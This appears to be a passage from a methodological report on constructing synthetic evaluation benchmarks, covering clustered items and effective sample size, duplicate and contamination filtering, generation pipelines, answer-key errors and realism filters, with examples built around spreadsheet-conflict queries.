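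That number is probably too low. When De Silva and colleagues calculated intervals with the rule as the unit, the intervals were 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones, which corresponds to about 500 independent questions. By either estimate, the effective sample size is less than 10% of the number of questions. The p-value for the difference between the top two models was 0.15 when the test treated every question as independent, and 0.51 when it compared the models rule by rule.

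For paired comparisons, the relevant correlation is between the differences in the two models' results. It can be tiny, because both models may find the same seeds hard, but its effect grows with group size. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined nine pairs of closely ranked models on MMLU-Pro, which has about 859 questions in each of 14 subjects. The median correlation was 0.001, yet the median design effect was 1.88. For two pairs, the design effects were 6.7 and 31.5, because the gap between the models came mostly from particular subjects.

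### Why resampling the set does not reveal the problem

A bootstrap that resamples single items wrongly treats all 500 spreadsheet conflicts as independent. The usual remedy is to resample whole seeds, keeping all 25 variations of each conflict together.

This works only if the set has many seeds. With two, a quarter of the resamples contain only the first, a quarter only the second, and half contain both. The bootstrap estimate of the variance between seeds is then, on average, half the true value. With one seed, every resample is identical and the interval has no width. In Qiu's SWE-bench tests, resampling whole repositories gave coverage of 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one.

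Information about how the assistant would do on seeds outside the set has to come from a pilot or earlier results. The same applies to the generator. If one model wrote all 500 conflicts, resampling them cannot show how the score would change with a different generator.

### Finding near-duplicates

Builders usually look for similarity in the text of the items, before they have any results. Exact matching is the check that needs the least computation. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, computes a short code called a hash from each normalised text and removes items whose codes match. This check misses items that describe the same spreadsheet conflict with one number changed.

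Word-overlap filters break each text into short runs of letters or words, then divide the number of runs that two texts share by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. MinHash estimates this ratio quickly for large sets. There is no standard threshold for counting two texts as near-duplicates. CuratorKIT's default is 0.85, while *NaturalReasoning* (2025), a set of 2.8 million questions, uses 0.55. *Everyday Physics in Korean Contexts* (2025) found only seven near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.6. The questions may have been varied, or the generator may just have reworded similar questions well enough to pass the filter.

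Word overlap can miss similar items and flag different ones. "The ledger and the stock count disagree" and "Why don't my sales match what's in the warehouse?" share almost no wording but may call for the same steps. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that word-overlap filters can flag different problems just because they share an opening or a template. The paper's own filter removed a question only if its whole text appeared inside another, which still eliminated 27.2% of the math problems.

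Embedding filters can catch reworded items. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The filter compares the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. The right cut-off varies by subject. *UGMathBench* (2025), a set of undergraduate math problems, used thresholds from 0.86 for algebra to 0.96 for set theory and logic, chosen by inspecting pairs by hand. The algebra section shrank from 4,663 problems to 583.

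High similarity does not guarantee a duplicate either. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), a question about the largest planet and one about the largest moon had a similarity of up to 0.83. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to check matches between coding problems and training data, and found that only 60–85% of matches above a similarity of 0.8 were true duplicates. *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) uses embeddings only to flag pairs above 0.90, then asks a language model whether the two tasks are functionally identical.

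The hardest case is items that share a reasoning pattern but differ in setting. Checking a sales ledger against a stock count and checking a payroll file against a staff list are different topics, but both may depend on finding a duplicated row. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, instruct the generator to treat two questions as duplicates if the same mental steps solve both. Their final filter is narrower. It compares embeddings at a threshold of 0.90, and it removed 151 of about 2,000 accepted questions. *DESIGNER* (2025) instead extracts the "design logic" of existing questions, removes near-duplicate logics, and generates new questions from the rest.

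Text filters don't measure ρ, though. The assistant can fail for the same reason on two conflicts that pass every threshold, while nearly identical conflicts can differ in the one number that affects the result. Filtering can reduce the clustering, but a builder needs results from several items per seed to know how much remains.

### The Vendi score

A filter compares items two at a time, while the Vendi score summarises the diversity of a whole set. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, start with a table of the similarity between every pair of items, with 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones. They divide the table by *n* and compute its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1 and roughly give the share of the set along each independent direction of variation. The score is:

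Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

If all *n* items are completely different, every eigenvalue is 1/*n* and the score is *n*. If all are identical, the score is 1. For two items with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. At a similarity of 0.9, these are 0.95 and 0.05, and the pair counts as 1.22 items. At 0.7, it counts as 1.53.

The Vendi score should not be used in a standard error, even though it resembles an effective number of items, because it depends on the texts and the chosen similarity function, not on test results. The score also has several versions. According to *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), the version of infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates, while versions of small order are more sensitive to rare items.

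Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 diversity measures on sets in which they controlled the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread across them, and how far apart the topics were. On Wikipedia sentences, no measure ranked the sets reliably on all three. Graph Entropy did best overall, with an average correlation of 0.88 between its rankings and the true order, compared with 0.77 for the standard Vendi score. Su and colleagues advise against using the average distance between pairs of items, a popular measure. The embedding model also affected how well individual measures did, so a builder should compare Vendi scores only when the same model produced the embeddings.

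### Repetition in what generators write

Language models tend to repeat themselves on open-ended prompts. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended queries. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word. Splitting item generation between two models may therefore add less variety than a benchmark builder expects.

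In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with those for answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ. Answers to the *same* prompt that express different ideas have a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

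Schaeffer and colleagues' own data also show heavy concentration. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. People might do the same, and neither study had a usable human baseline. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which includes human answers to the same prompts, found the effect widespread across languages. None of these studies asked for test items, but "write a query about conflicting spreadsheets" is also an open-ended prompt, and most of the answers could easily be about missing rows.

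Rewording the prompt helps less than diversity scores suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. This raised the effective rank of the pooled answers, a close relative of the Vendi score, from 43.7 to 120.2. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. The most common idea did fall from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. A builder relying on an embedding measure alone could mistake new wording for new kinds of conflict.

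Another approach is to ask for many answers in one prompt, so that the model can avoid what it has already written. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), Llama 8B covered 48% of the possible answers to simple questions when it listed ten, and 92% when it listed 100. Verbalized sampling, which also asks for the probability of each answer, did about as well as plain listing with Llama (94%) but worse with GPT-4o (87%, compared with 93%).

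Builders who can modify the model have more options. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restored some layers to their state before the final stages of training and found that this added variety beyond that from verbalized sampling. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), when models were asked for unrelated words, their ten most frequent words made up 25.5% of their output. Adjusting the weights cut this share by 10.2 percentage points but reduced repetition in longer answers by only 2–6%.

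For the company, adding seeds is a more reliable fix than improving the prompt. At ρ = 0.74, 100 seeds with one item each give nearly four times the effective sample size of 20 seeds with 25 items each.

### Copies of public and training data

Duplicates within a test set make its score less precise but do not by themselves bias it. Items that copy material from the evaluated model's training data can raise the score. Generated items may be such copies, because the generator was usually trained on the same public benchmarks and tutorials as the evaluated model and may reproduce them in new words.

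Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for reworded versions of benchmark problems. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition problems. Together, the filters that developers normally use to remove test items from training data caught only 11% of the reworded CodeForces copies and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

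To measure the effect, they trained three models on 10,000 examples, including 500 reworded copies of items from half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. Scores on the *other* half were 10 to 11 points higher than after the same training without the copies. For Olmo, part of the gap arose because the model trained without copies got worse. The effect varied by benchmark, and in a separate experiment, training on reworded logic-grid puzzles barely raised scores or even lowered them. But the MuSR result suggests that scores on a generated test set could be inflated just because it imitates the format of a public benchmark, even if none of its items is a copy.

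A builder therefore needs to check separately for near-duplicates within the set and for overlap with public benchmarks. *NaturalReasoning* first removes near-duplicates, then looks for any run of 13 words shared with public benchmarks, which eliminated only 0.026% of its questions. *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* compared hashes with benchmark problems and found no overlap, but this rules out only exact copies. Even a thorough comparison with public benchmarks cannot show what else was in a model's training data, as *Agents-as-Peers* acknowledges.

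## Construction reports: how the missing items are generated

Builders determine much of a synthetic set's variety, and introduce many of its faults, while generating the items. Their papers usually describe the steps and how many candidates survived each one, and sometimes report the cost. These reports can show that filling a category is feasible, but not that a model's score on the new items is right, because that takes a comparison with real queries.

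Most builders work in roughly the same order. They decide on the categories, count the real items in each, set a target and write a specification. A generator then produces candidates. The builders confirm each candidate's category, check its answer key, filter out unrealistic items, remove duplicates and have people audit a sample.

### Categories, counts and targets

Counting test items by topic can reveal unplanned gaps. In *Coverage, Not Averages*, Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026) sorted the medical documents in NFCorpus, a test collection for search engines, into 326 topic clusters and matched each test query to a cluster. They found 26 clusters that held 17.3% of the documents but only 1.1% of the queries. One cluster, on immune cells, had 122 documents and a single query. Search systems also tended to do worse on these thinly tested clusters, a weakness that was not visible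 in the overall score.

*A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) summarises such counts as Coverage(*k*), the share of category groups with at least *k* items. If all 40 of the company's categories have at least one query but only 31 have 100 or more, Coverage(1) is 100% and Coverage(100) is 77.5%. These figures depend on the accuracy of the category labels, so the paper suggests recomputing them without the items that fit their labels worst.

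The target for each category should count only accepted items, because filters remove more items from some categories than from others. In *PIPE-Cypher*, Ranganath and Raghavendra (2026) generated questions to test whether models can query databases of linked records, such as bank accounts and transfers. They set an equal target for each of eight question types. When the first run left some types below target, they reran the generator for only those types and ended with 3,000 accepted items from 4,925 candidates.

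Suppose the company aims for 150 accepted spreadsheet conflicts, enough to detect a gap of about 10 points between two models if the items are independent.

### A specification for spreadsheet conflicts

The specification defines what counts as an item and what makes one invalid. The company's might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | A user supplies two spreadsheets that disagree about the same quantity, and asks which is right or why they differ |
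| Excluded | Formula errors within one file; merging files that agree |
| File pairs | Sales ledger and stock count; payroll file and staff list; invoices and bank statement; two versions of a budget |
| Causes | Duplicated row; missing row; mixed currencies; different cut-off dates |
| Wording | Three in four are vague complaints, as in the log; the rest mention a suspected cause |
| Answer key | The correct figure and the cause, or "the files do not settle it" |
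| Reject if | The message gives away the answer, or the files support an answer other than the key |

The company can get most of the answer key without using a model to solve the test items. A script takes two files that agree and changes one so that they conflict, so the company knows what the conflict is before the generator writes the user's message.

Other builders also fix the answer first. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) test judge models on pairs of conversations, one of which contains a flaw. They choose the type of flaw before generation and tell the generator which turn to put it in. Ranganath and Raghavendra search the database for values that return a result, then build the question around them, which avoids plausible questions that have no answer in the data.

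### Ways of steering the generator

The simplest method is to give the generator a description of the category and ask for queries. Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar warn in their hamel.dev guide that this produces generic and repetitive results. It also made categories hard to fill evenly in Ranganath and Raghavendra's tests, where unconstrained generation did not reach the target of 100 items for all eight question types, while every constrained version of their pipeline did.

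Husain and Shankar recommend combining attributes before writing queries. A developer lists the ways queries vary and writes about 20 combinations by hand, and a model then adds more. A separate prompt turns each combination into a query, which reduces repeated phrasing. The company's four file pairs, four causes and two kinds of wording give 32 combinations. Some make no sense, such as a currency error in a headcount, so a model has to filter the list. Asking a model directly for sensible combinations gives more realistic ones, according to the guide, but misses rare ones, which is a serious drawback when filling a rare category.

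Real queries can supply wording that a model would not invent. Ranganath and Raghavendra's pipeline accepts questions from customers or logs as seeds, and replaces specific names and values with placeholders before showing examples to the generator. The generated items can still be close to the seeds and templates. A random selection of their accepted items had only about one distinct query structure per 16 items, and selecting for variety improved this to about one per seven. The company also has to keep some of its 20 real queries out of the seeds, because a query that the generator has imitated is a poor check on whether its output looks real.

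Generating items from source documents spreads them across topics and usually supplies the answer too. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue track* split each domain's six Wikipedia pages evenly between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o, so neither model wrote all the items in a domain. But a document does not show whether anyone would ask about it, or how. *Lean Finder* (2025), a search engine for a library of computer-checked mathematics, addresses this by grouping real queries into five kinds. A model picks the kinds that suit each mathematical statement and writes only those. This produced 582,102 queries, which the developers used for training rather than testing.

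Personas are meant to vary the user instead of the topic. Evidence on them is mixed, and one difficulty is separating the persona's effect from the request's. *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* addresses this by giving each model the same car searches under all nine prompt settings.

Dividing broad categories into subcategories can produce test items without real examples. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, needed chats with a known mix of topics to test a system that summarises how people use Claude. They wrote 20 broad categories by hand, had Claude divide them into subcategories, and had it write several prompts for each, varying length, tone and language at random. Claude then continued each conversation, which gave 19,476 chats in 15 languages. Because Claude generated the subcategories without real examples, this method can miss requests that only a log would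 reveal.

Synthetic generation can also work less well for sensitive categories. Tamkin and colleagues made a similar set on harmful topics, and their system assigned 84% of those chats to the right category, compared with 94% of the ordinary ones. They think the drop came partly from worse items, because the model wrote them evasively.

For spreadsheet conflicts, it makes sense to plant errors for the answer key, combine attributes for coverage, and use some of the real queries for wording.

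### Three invented candidates

In one candidate item, the user writes, "sales says 340 blue mugs sold in march but stock sheet has 310 going out?? which is it". The ledger lists order 2217, for 30 mugs, twice with the same invoice number, so the answer key is 310. This is a good item because the user has not explained the problem, the files contain the evidence, and only one answer fits.

The next candidate has the same message but a different planted error. The script deleted a delivery of 30 mugs from the stock sheet, so the answer in the key is 340, with a missing row as the cause. However, nothing in the files shows that those mugs ever left the warehouse, and the customer may have cancelled the order. An assistant that says the files do not settle the question is right, but it would be graded wrong against the key. The company knows what it changed because it planted the error, but that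 does not guarantee that anyone could work this out from the files.

The last candidate reads, "The ledger shows 340 units because order 2217 was entered twice. The stock count shows 310. Determine the correct number of units sold." The answer key is correct, but the message gives away the cause, so the assistant does not need to open either file. For a similar reason, reviewers of *DeepSynth-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of survey writing, discarded items whose questions were so detailed that a model could easily infer the scoring checklist.

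### Checking the category and the answer key

A model can check each candidate's category by reading the item without its intended label and choosing from the full list of categories. This would catch a spreadsheet item that is really about a broken formula. It might miss the last mug item, which mentions two conflicting files but tests little more than reading.

Changing what the model can see is a better test for that fault. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026) runs each candidate under several controlled contexts to check, among other things, that it is answerable and that a model cannot answer it from memory. The company could run its assistant with and without the spreadsheets. If the assistant gets the right total without them, the message probably reveals it.

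Builders often check the answer key by having a model solve the item several times and looking for disagreement. This helps, but models can agree on a wrong answer. In *X-Coder* (2026), which generated programming tasks for training, people examined 150 tasks and found that 12.7% had a wrong reference solution despite two rounds of automatic verification. The test outputs had the same error rate, and 94% of the wrong outputs came from one fault. Tasks without a defined input and output format got tests with empty expected answers. A simple rule could remove those tests, so looking for a common cause is worthwhile before checking every item by hand.

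Some faulty items are worth keeping with a new answer key. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) found three recurring faults in the keys of a medical calculation benchmark: wrong values taken from the patient's record, wrong arithmetic rules, and questions that the record could not answer. For the unanswerable questions, it proposes changing the key to "not available" and telling models they may abstain. The mug item with the missing delivery could be kept in the same way.

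Realism filters and duplicate removal come next, and both reduce the set further.

### How many candidates survive

The yield, or share of candidates kept after checking, ranges from nearly all to almost none. *OmniACBench* (2026), a test of how well models adapt their voice to context, kept 3,559 of 3,640 candidates. Its checks covered fairly simple properties, such as whether a paraphrase kept the original meaning. For *SkillGenBench* (2026), a benchmark of pipelines that write skills for AI agents, reviewers kept 187 of 678 tasks. Each had to meet five criteria, including having test cases that cover unusual conditions and materials that do not leak the answer.

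*ScholarQuest* (2026), a benchmark for academic paper search, had the lowest yield. It generated 39,888 queries, kept 13,097 after removing exact duplicates, and released 1,111.

| Benchmark | Candidates | Kept | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OmniACBench* | 3,640 | 3,559 | 98% |
| Ranganath and Raghavendra | 4,925 | 3,000 | 61% |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,200 | 652 | 54% |
| *DeepSynth-Eval* | 322 | 96 | 30% |
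| *SkillGenBench* | 678 | 187 | 28% |
| *ScholarQuest* | 39,888 | 1,111 | 3% |

The company would need about 280 candidates to get 150 accepted items at Tang and colleagues' yield, and about 540 at *SkillGenBench*'s. A high yield alone is weak evidence of quality, because it may come from a good generator or from lenient checks.

Filtering also changes the mix of items. In *ScholarQuest*, comparison queries fell from 30.9% of the deduplicated pool to 15.3% of the released set. About 4% of them were kept, compared with 10% of the other queries. The number of topics fell from 1,308 to 373 over the same steps. In Tang and colleagues' work, a check that the source document supports every claim removed 29% of the remaining biomedical pairs but only 11% of the machine learning pairs. If the company's filters remove vague complaints more often than precise questions, the accepted set will no longer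 have the specified three-to-one ratio.

### Auditing a sample

Audits of finished sets report very different fault rates, partly because the teams counted different things as faults. For *MisleadQA* (2026), two annotators checked each of 150 items and confirmed one fault (0.7%). They could see the intended answer, which may have made it easier to accept. In *MIRROR* (2026), one author disagreed with the automatic label on 42 of 420 items but classed only one as a labelling error, attributing the others to response parsing or ambiguous cases. Tang and colleagues found 17 ambiguous or wrongly labelled pairs among 120 (14%).

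Most audits also check too few items to estimate the error rate in a single category well. Ranganath and Raghavendra checked 80 candidates and found none that their judge model had wrongly accepted. Their reported rates imply that the judge had accepted 40 of the 80, so the share of bad items among those accepted could still be as high as 7%. Those 40 were spread over eight question types, or about five each. People can check every item in a category of 150, which takes about 12 hours at five minutes per item.

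### Filling real gaps: SORRY-Bench and MME-Safety

For SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues relied mostly on people to fill the gaps in earlier safety datasets, where fraud was more than three times as common as self-harm. Nine graduate students and scholars each collected ten prompts for each of about five categories. They started with 3,656 prompts from the earlier datasets, which they could select or adapt. Where these ran out, they wrote new ones and could use a search engine or an AI assistant. Some of the prompts may therefore be partly synthetic, but SORRY-Bench was not generated automatically. Only 26 of the 440 finished prompts were identical to earlier ones.

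One person handled each category, so a difference between two categories may partly reflect how those two people write. Xie and colleagues later added 20 altered versions of every prompt, 11 of them rewritten by GPT-4 in styles such as slang or an appeal to authority. These versions show how wording affects refusals, but they add no new seed prompts to a category.

Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) relied much more on generation to build *MME-Safety*, a benchmark that tests how models respond to harmful requests made with an image and a text. It sorts items into nine types of risk and rates, on three levels, how well the image and the text each hide the harmful intent. They screened two earlier datasets by hand and kept 559 pairs, which left some combinations with few or no items. For example, there were no malware items in which the image and the text each looked harmless alone.

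To fill these gaps, Shi and colleagues held guided conversations with GPT-4o to develop ideas and turn them into reusable templates. They also designed image-text pairs by rule. For the fraud category, for example, they paired a picture of an elderly person with a text about gaining trust. Four annotators cross-checked the items. The finished set has 3,801 pairs. Each of the nine combinations of image and text levels contains 10.6% to 11.4% of the pairs, and each risk category contains 7.4% to 14.8%.

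Generation can therefore fill combinations that earlier datasets lack entirely. However, the balanced items are not equally informative. Many are versions of the same original pair with more or less explicit text, and others share a template, so the effective number of items is probably well below 3,801.

### BenchMaker, component by component

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, tried to automate the whole process. Their system, BenchMaker, starts from a short description of the ability to test. The generator, GPT-4o mini by default, expands this into a fuller specification, a pool of attributes and a list of ways to make items harder. It then builds each item as follows:

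1. It receives randomly chosen attributes and writes five candidates, checking the question, reasoning and answer at each step and starting again if it finds an error.
2. BenchMaker keeps the candidate whose vocabulary differs most from the earlier items that the generator saw as examples.
3. The generator answers the question several times. The share of answers that disagree with the key becomes the item's difficulty rating.
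4. If the most common answer differs from the key, the generator compares the reasoning behind the two and chooses one.
5. BenchMaker shows some of the hardest items so far to the generator and asks for something harder and different. Items that have often served as examples get a lower priority, to limit repetition.

Yuan and colleagues tested 21 models on the generated sets and on three human-made benchmarks. The correlation between models' scores on the generated and human-made sets was 0.931 for math, 0.969 for language understanding and 0.946 for commonsense reasoning. For math, they also added the components one by one. The table's ratings of the answer keys come from a judge model and are scaled so that the human-made benchmark equals 1.

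| Version | Correctness of keys | Error rate on hardest items | Correlation with human-made set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 0.69 | 57% | 0.65 |
| Adding variety | 0.66 | 55% | 0.78 |
| Adding checks at each step | 0.93 | 48% | 0.79 |
| Adding comparison of conflicting answers | 0.99 | 43% | 0.85 |
| Adding hard items as examples | 0.97 | 60% | 0.90 |
| Adding difficulty strategies (full system) | 0.92 | 65% | 0.93 |

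The two correction steps improved the answer keys most. They also made the hardest items look easier, probably because wrong keys had made some items seem hard. The steps that raised difficulty then made the keys somewhat worse, while the correlation kept rising. Assigning personas to the generator did not help much with math, especially with variety of meaning.

An item cost about half a cent and took about 0.4 minutes to generate, so 150 would cost 75 cents, but checking them costs far more. When Yuan and colleagues examined 80 items by hand, three had wrong answer keys and three were confusing, a fault rate of 7.5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 15%. A judge model caught only three of the six. Some of the sample items printed in the paper are also poor. One refers to a diagram, although it is text only. Another asks how an overlooked sister would reply to her brother and offers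 four answers that all mix congratulations with hurt feelings, so the answer key looks arbitrary.

The high correlations show that BenchMaker puts models in nearly the same order as the human-made tests. Ordering these 21 models, which range from small ones released in 2023 to much stronger ones, is easier than ordering two close competitors. Correlation also doesn't show that the scores are right, since it would not change if every model scored 15 points lower on the generated items. BenchMaker deliberately makes its items harder, so a company that wants to know how often its assistant succeeds with real users should leave out the steps that add difficulty.

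### What wrong answer keys do to a score

Suppose a share *K* of items have wrong keys, a model's true success rate is θ, and it matches a wrong key with probability *p*. Its expected score is:

score = (1 − *K*)θ + *Kp*

If 5% of the answer keys are wrong and models never match the wrong keys, a perfect model scores 95% and a model with a true success rate of 60% scores 57%, so better models lose more. Wrong keys distort the measured failure rate most when failures are rare. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% would appear to fail about 6% of the time. In a test that requires 299 items without a failure, a perfect assistant would appear to fail about 15.

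Human-made tests contain errors too. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Eight models scored on average 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items that had contained errors.

Faulty scoring can also raise scores. *Veritas* (2026) examined the official scoring programs of several benchmarks for AI agents and found them too lenient more often than too strict. In DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a correct solution with one piece removed. A spreadsheet item that checks only the total would also reward an assistant that guesses which file is right.

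Yuan and colleagues use the formula above to ask whether wrong keys can change the ranking of two models, A and B. If both match wrong keys equally often, the *Kp* terms cancel:

score of A − score of B = (1 − *K*)(θ_A − θ_B)

The better model still has the higher expected score. They then test the observed gap in the usual way, where *a* and *b* are the two scores and *N* is the number of items:

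*z* = (*a* − *b*) / √((*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))/*N*)

Because *K* does not appear in this formula, they conclude that wrong keys do not affect the statistical significance of a ranking. Wrong keys do not change the rate of false alarms, but they shrink the gap between models' scores, which makes real differences harder to detect. If two models have true success rates of 80% and 70%, and 7.5% of items have wrong keys that neither model matches, their expected scores are 74% and about 65%. The number of items needed for each model then rises from about 290 to about 385.

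The assumption that both models match wrong keys equally often can also fail. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) studied reward models, which score answers during training. One agreed with wrong labels 78% of the time, while its peers did so 38% of the time, possibly because it had seen the benchmark. If 7.5% of keys were wrong, a difference that large would give one model an unearned advantage of 3 points, and adding test items would not reduce it.

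A model may gain a similar advantage on items it wrote itself, because it could repeat its mistakes from the answer key. Tang and colleagues found a strong advantage for the generating model, though they did not trace it to wrong keys. GPT-5.5, which generated and checked their items, ranked second of 21 judges. When Claude Opus 4.7 generated the items instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third, while the other 19 stayed in almost the same order. The company should therefore not generate items with a model it plans to test.

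Results from many models can help find the remaining errors. The audit flagged suspicious items using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates item difficulty and model ability together. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Tang and colleagues use a cruder rule and drop the hardest 5% of items, where their own audit found the most errors. This also removes legitimately difficult items, so in a small category it is better for a person to read the suspicious items before deleting any.

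## Controlled tests: how realism filters work and what they miss

An item can have sound files and a correct answer key and still not read like something a user would send. For example, the generator might write, "Please perform a comprehensive reconciliation of the attached ledger and inventory report, identifying the root cause of any discrepancy," while users in the company's log write things like "totals dont match??". A realism filter should discard the first message and keep the second.

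Builders can find out whether a filter does this by running it on items whose status is already known, such as real queries or items with deliberate faults. In published tests of this kind, filters and quality measures usually catch crude faults. They can also reject real material, which builders will not notice if they look only at the accepted items.

### Five kinds of filter

| Filter | Question it answers | Real items needed |
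|---|---|---|
| Judge model with a rubric | Does the item fit a written description of a realistic query? | None |
| Judge model with real examples | Does it look as real as these? | A few |
| Trained classifier | Is it more typical of the real set or the synthetic set? | Usually hundreds |
| Embedding distance | Is there a real query with a similar meaning? | Enough to cover the category |
| Human review | Would someone who knows the users expect to see it? | None, but the reviewer must know the users |

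A rubric describes how the builder thinks real users write. In *PQR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave human reviewers a three-point scale for questions to a shopping assistant. A question gets 1 if it resembles a command, a database query or an expert's analysis, 2 if it is plausible but wordy or formal, and 3 if a shopper would naturally ask it. A rubric requires no real queries, but using one won't correct the builder's mistakes about how users write.

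Showing the judge real examples reduces that risk. *Amalgam* (Kapenekakis, Thomsen and colleagues, 2026) generates records such as hospital admissions. For each synthetic record, it finds the most similar real ones, shows them to a judge model as real examples, and asks the judge to rate the synthetic record from 1 to 5. The similarity score adds 1/*p* for every value two records share, where *p* is how common the value is. An unusual patient is therefore compared mainly with other unusual patients, which is a sensible precaution in a rare category.

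A trained classifier learns from labelled real and synthetic items. If the training set contains equal numbers of each and the classifier learns perfectly, the probability it gives that an item is real is *r*/(*r* + *s*), where *r* and *s* are how often such items occur in the real and synthetic sets. A value of 0.9 means the item is nine times as common among real queries as among synthetic ones. The classifier may use any difference between the sets, including irrelevant ones like the format of file names. The company's 20 real queries are also far too few to train one. A language model prompted to guess whether an item is real can do a similar job without training.

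Embedding filters reject candidates that lie too far from every real item. *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) sets this cut-off from the data. A synthetic item counts as close if its distance to a real item is smaller than the usual distance between near neighbours. Precision is the share of synthetic items that pass. The same calculation in reverse gives recall, the share of real items with a synthetic item nearby. Low precision means the synthetic set contains items unlike any real one, and low recall means it lacks some kinds of real item.

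When there are few reference queries, embedding filters penalise anything missing from the log. A kind of conflict that makes up 5% of real spreadsheet conflicts has a 36% chance of not appearing among 20 real queries. A realistic example of it may then have no close neighbour among them.

Human reviewers can recognise a plausible query even when it appears in no log, but they don't always agree. The three reviewers in *PQR* all worked at e-commerce platforms and had built shopping assistants. Their agreement on realism was 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

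### Scoring real items with the same filter

A realism score is hard to interpret unless real items have been through the same filter. In *Amalgam*, synthetic records scored 3.8 out of 5 on average, real records scored 4.4 (4.7 in the paper's abstract), and records from an older statistical method scored 3.3. The synthetic records therefore scored about 0.6 points below real data, which is half the gap to a perfect score. Kapenekakis and colleagues kept the real records out of both the generation step and the examples shown to the judge.

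Lu and colleagues had three judge models rate real shoppers' questions, and the ratings averaged 4.51 out of 5. Two other runs, which appear to have used the same questions, averaged 4.67 and 4.61, so a difference of 0.15 between two generators could be noise.

In *PQR*, human reviewers gave real shoppers' questions an average of 2.69 out of 3, with a standard deviation of 0.71. This implies that about one rating in seven was a 1, the grade for clearly artificial questions. A filter that discarded everything with that grade would have removed roughly 14% of the real questions and about 13% of the generated ones.

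Realism scores also depend on which real text is used for comparison. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) generated 10,000 course reviews and compared their sentences with real ones using MAUVE, which measures how similar two collections of text are and has a maximum of 1. The synthetic sentences scored 0.23. Two samples from the same real source scored 0.98, but two different real sources scored only 0.63 against each other. Even real items will therefore probably look somewhat unrealistic if the reference queries come from a different product.

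A builder can test whether a realism filter is too strict by running it on real items, and whether it is too lenient by running it on items known to be poor. *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026) used both controls. It compared 150 generated search queries with human-written ones, and most comparisons were ties. Ties alone could mean that the judge cannot tell queries apart. But in the same check, the judge clearly favoured the generated queries over ones that a language model had written directly, which tended to be formal and overloaded with conditions.

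### Planted faults in SynAE

Wang and colleagues tested the measures themselves. Their toolkit assesses synthetic tests for AI agents that call software tools, such as a travel assistant that looks up attractions. Validity is the share of items whose tool calls or final answers accomplish the task, according to a judge model. Fidelity combines many comparisons with the real set, including precision, recall, the length of requests and the order in which agents use tools. Diversity combines the Vendi score with a measure of how evenly the items cover chosen attributes:

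attribute diversity = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of items with a particular combination, such as museums in Austin. With *C* possible combinations, the maximum is log *C*, reached when all are equally common.

The researchers treated three existing benchmarks as real data and damaged them in known ways. When they replaced correct tool calls or answers with wrong ones, measured validity fell by almost the same proportion as they had replaced. In another test, they hid random words and had a language model fill the gaps. In a third, they replaced part of the set with copies of a single conversation. The table shows results for 225 conversations about tourist attractions. Precision and recall refer to the assistant's final answers, and the Vendi score to the rest of the conversation.

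| Change to the set | Precision | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.8 |
| 10% of words hidden and refilled | 0.64 | 0.93 | 10.8 |
| 90% of words hidden and refilled | 0.24 | 0.69 | 25.0 |
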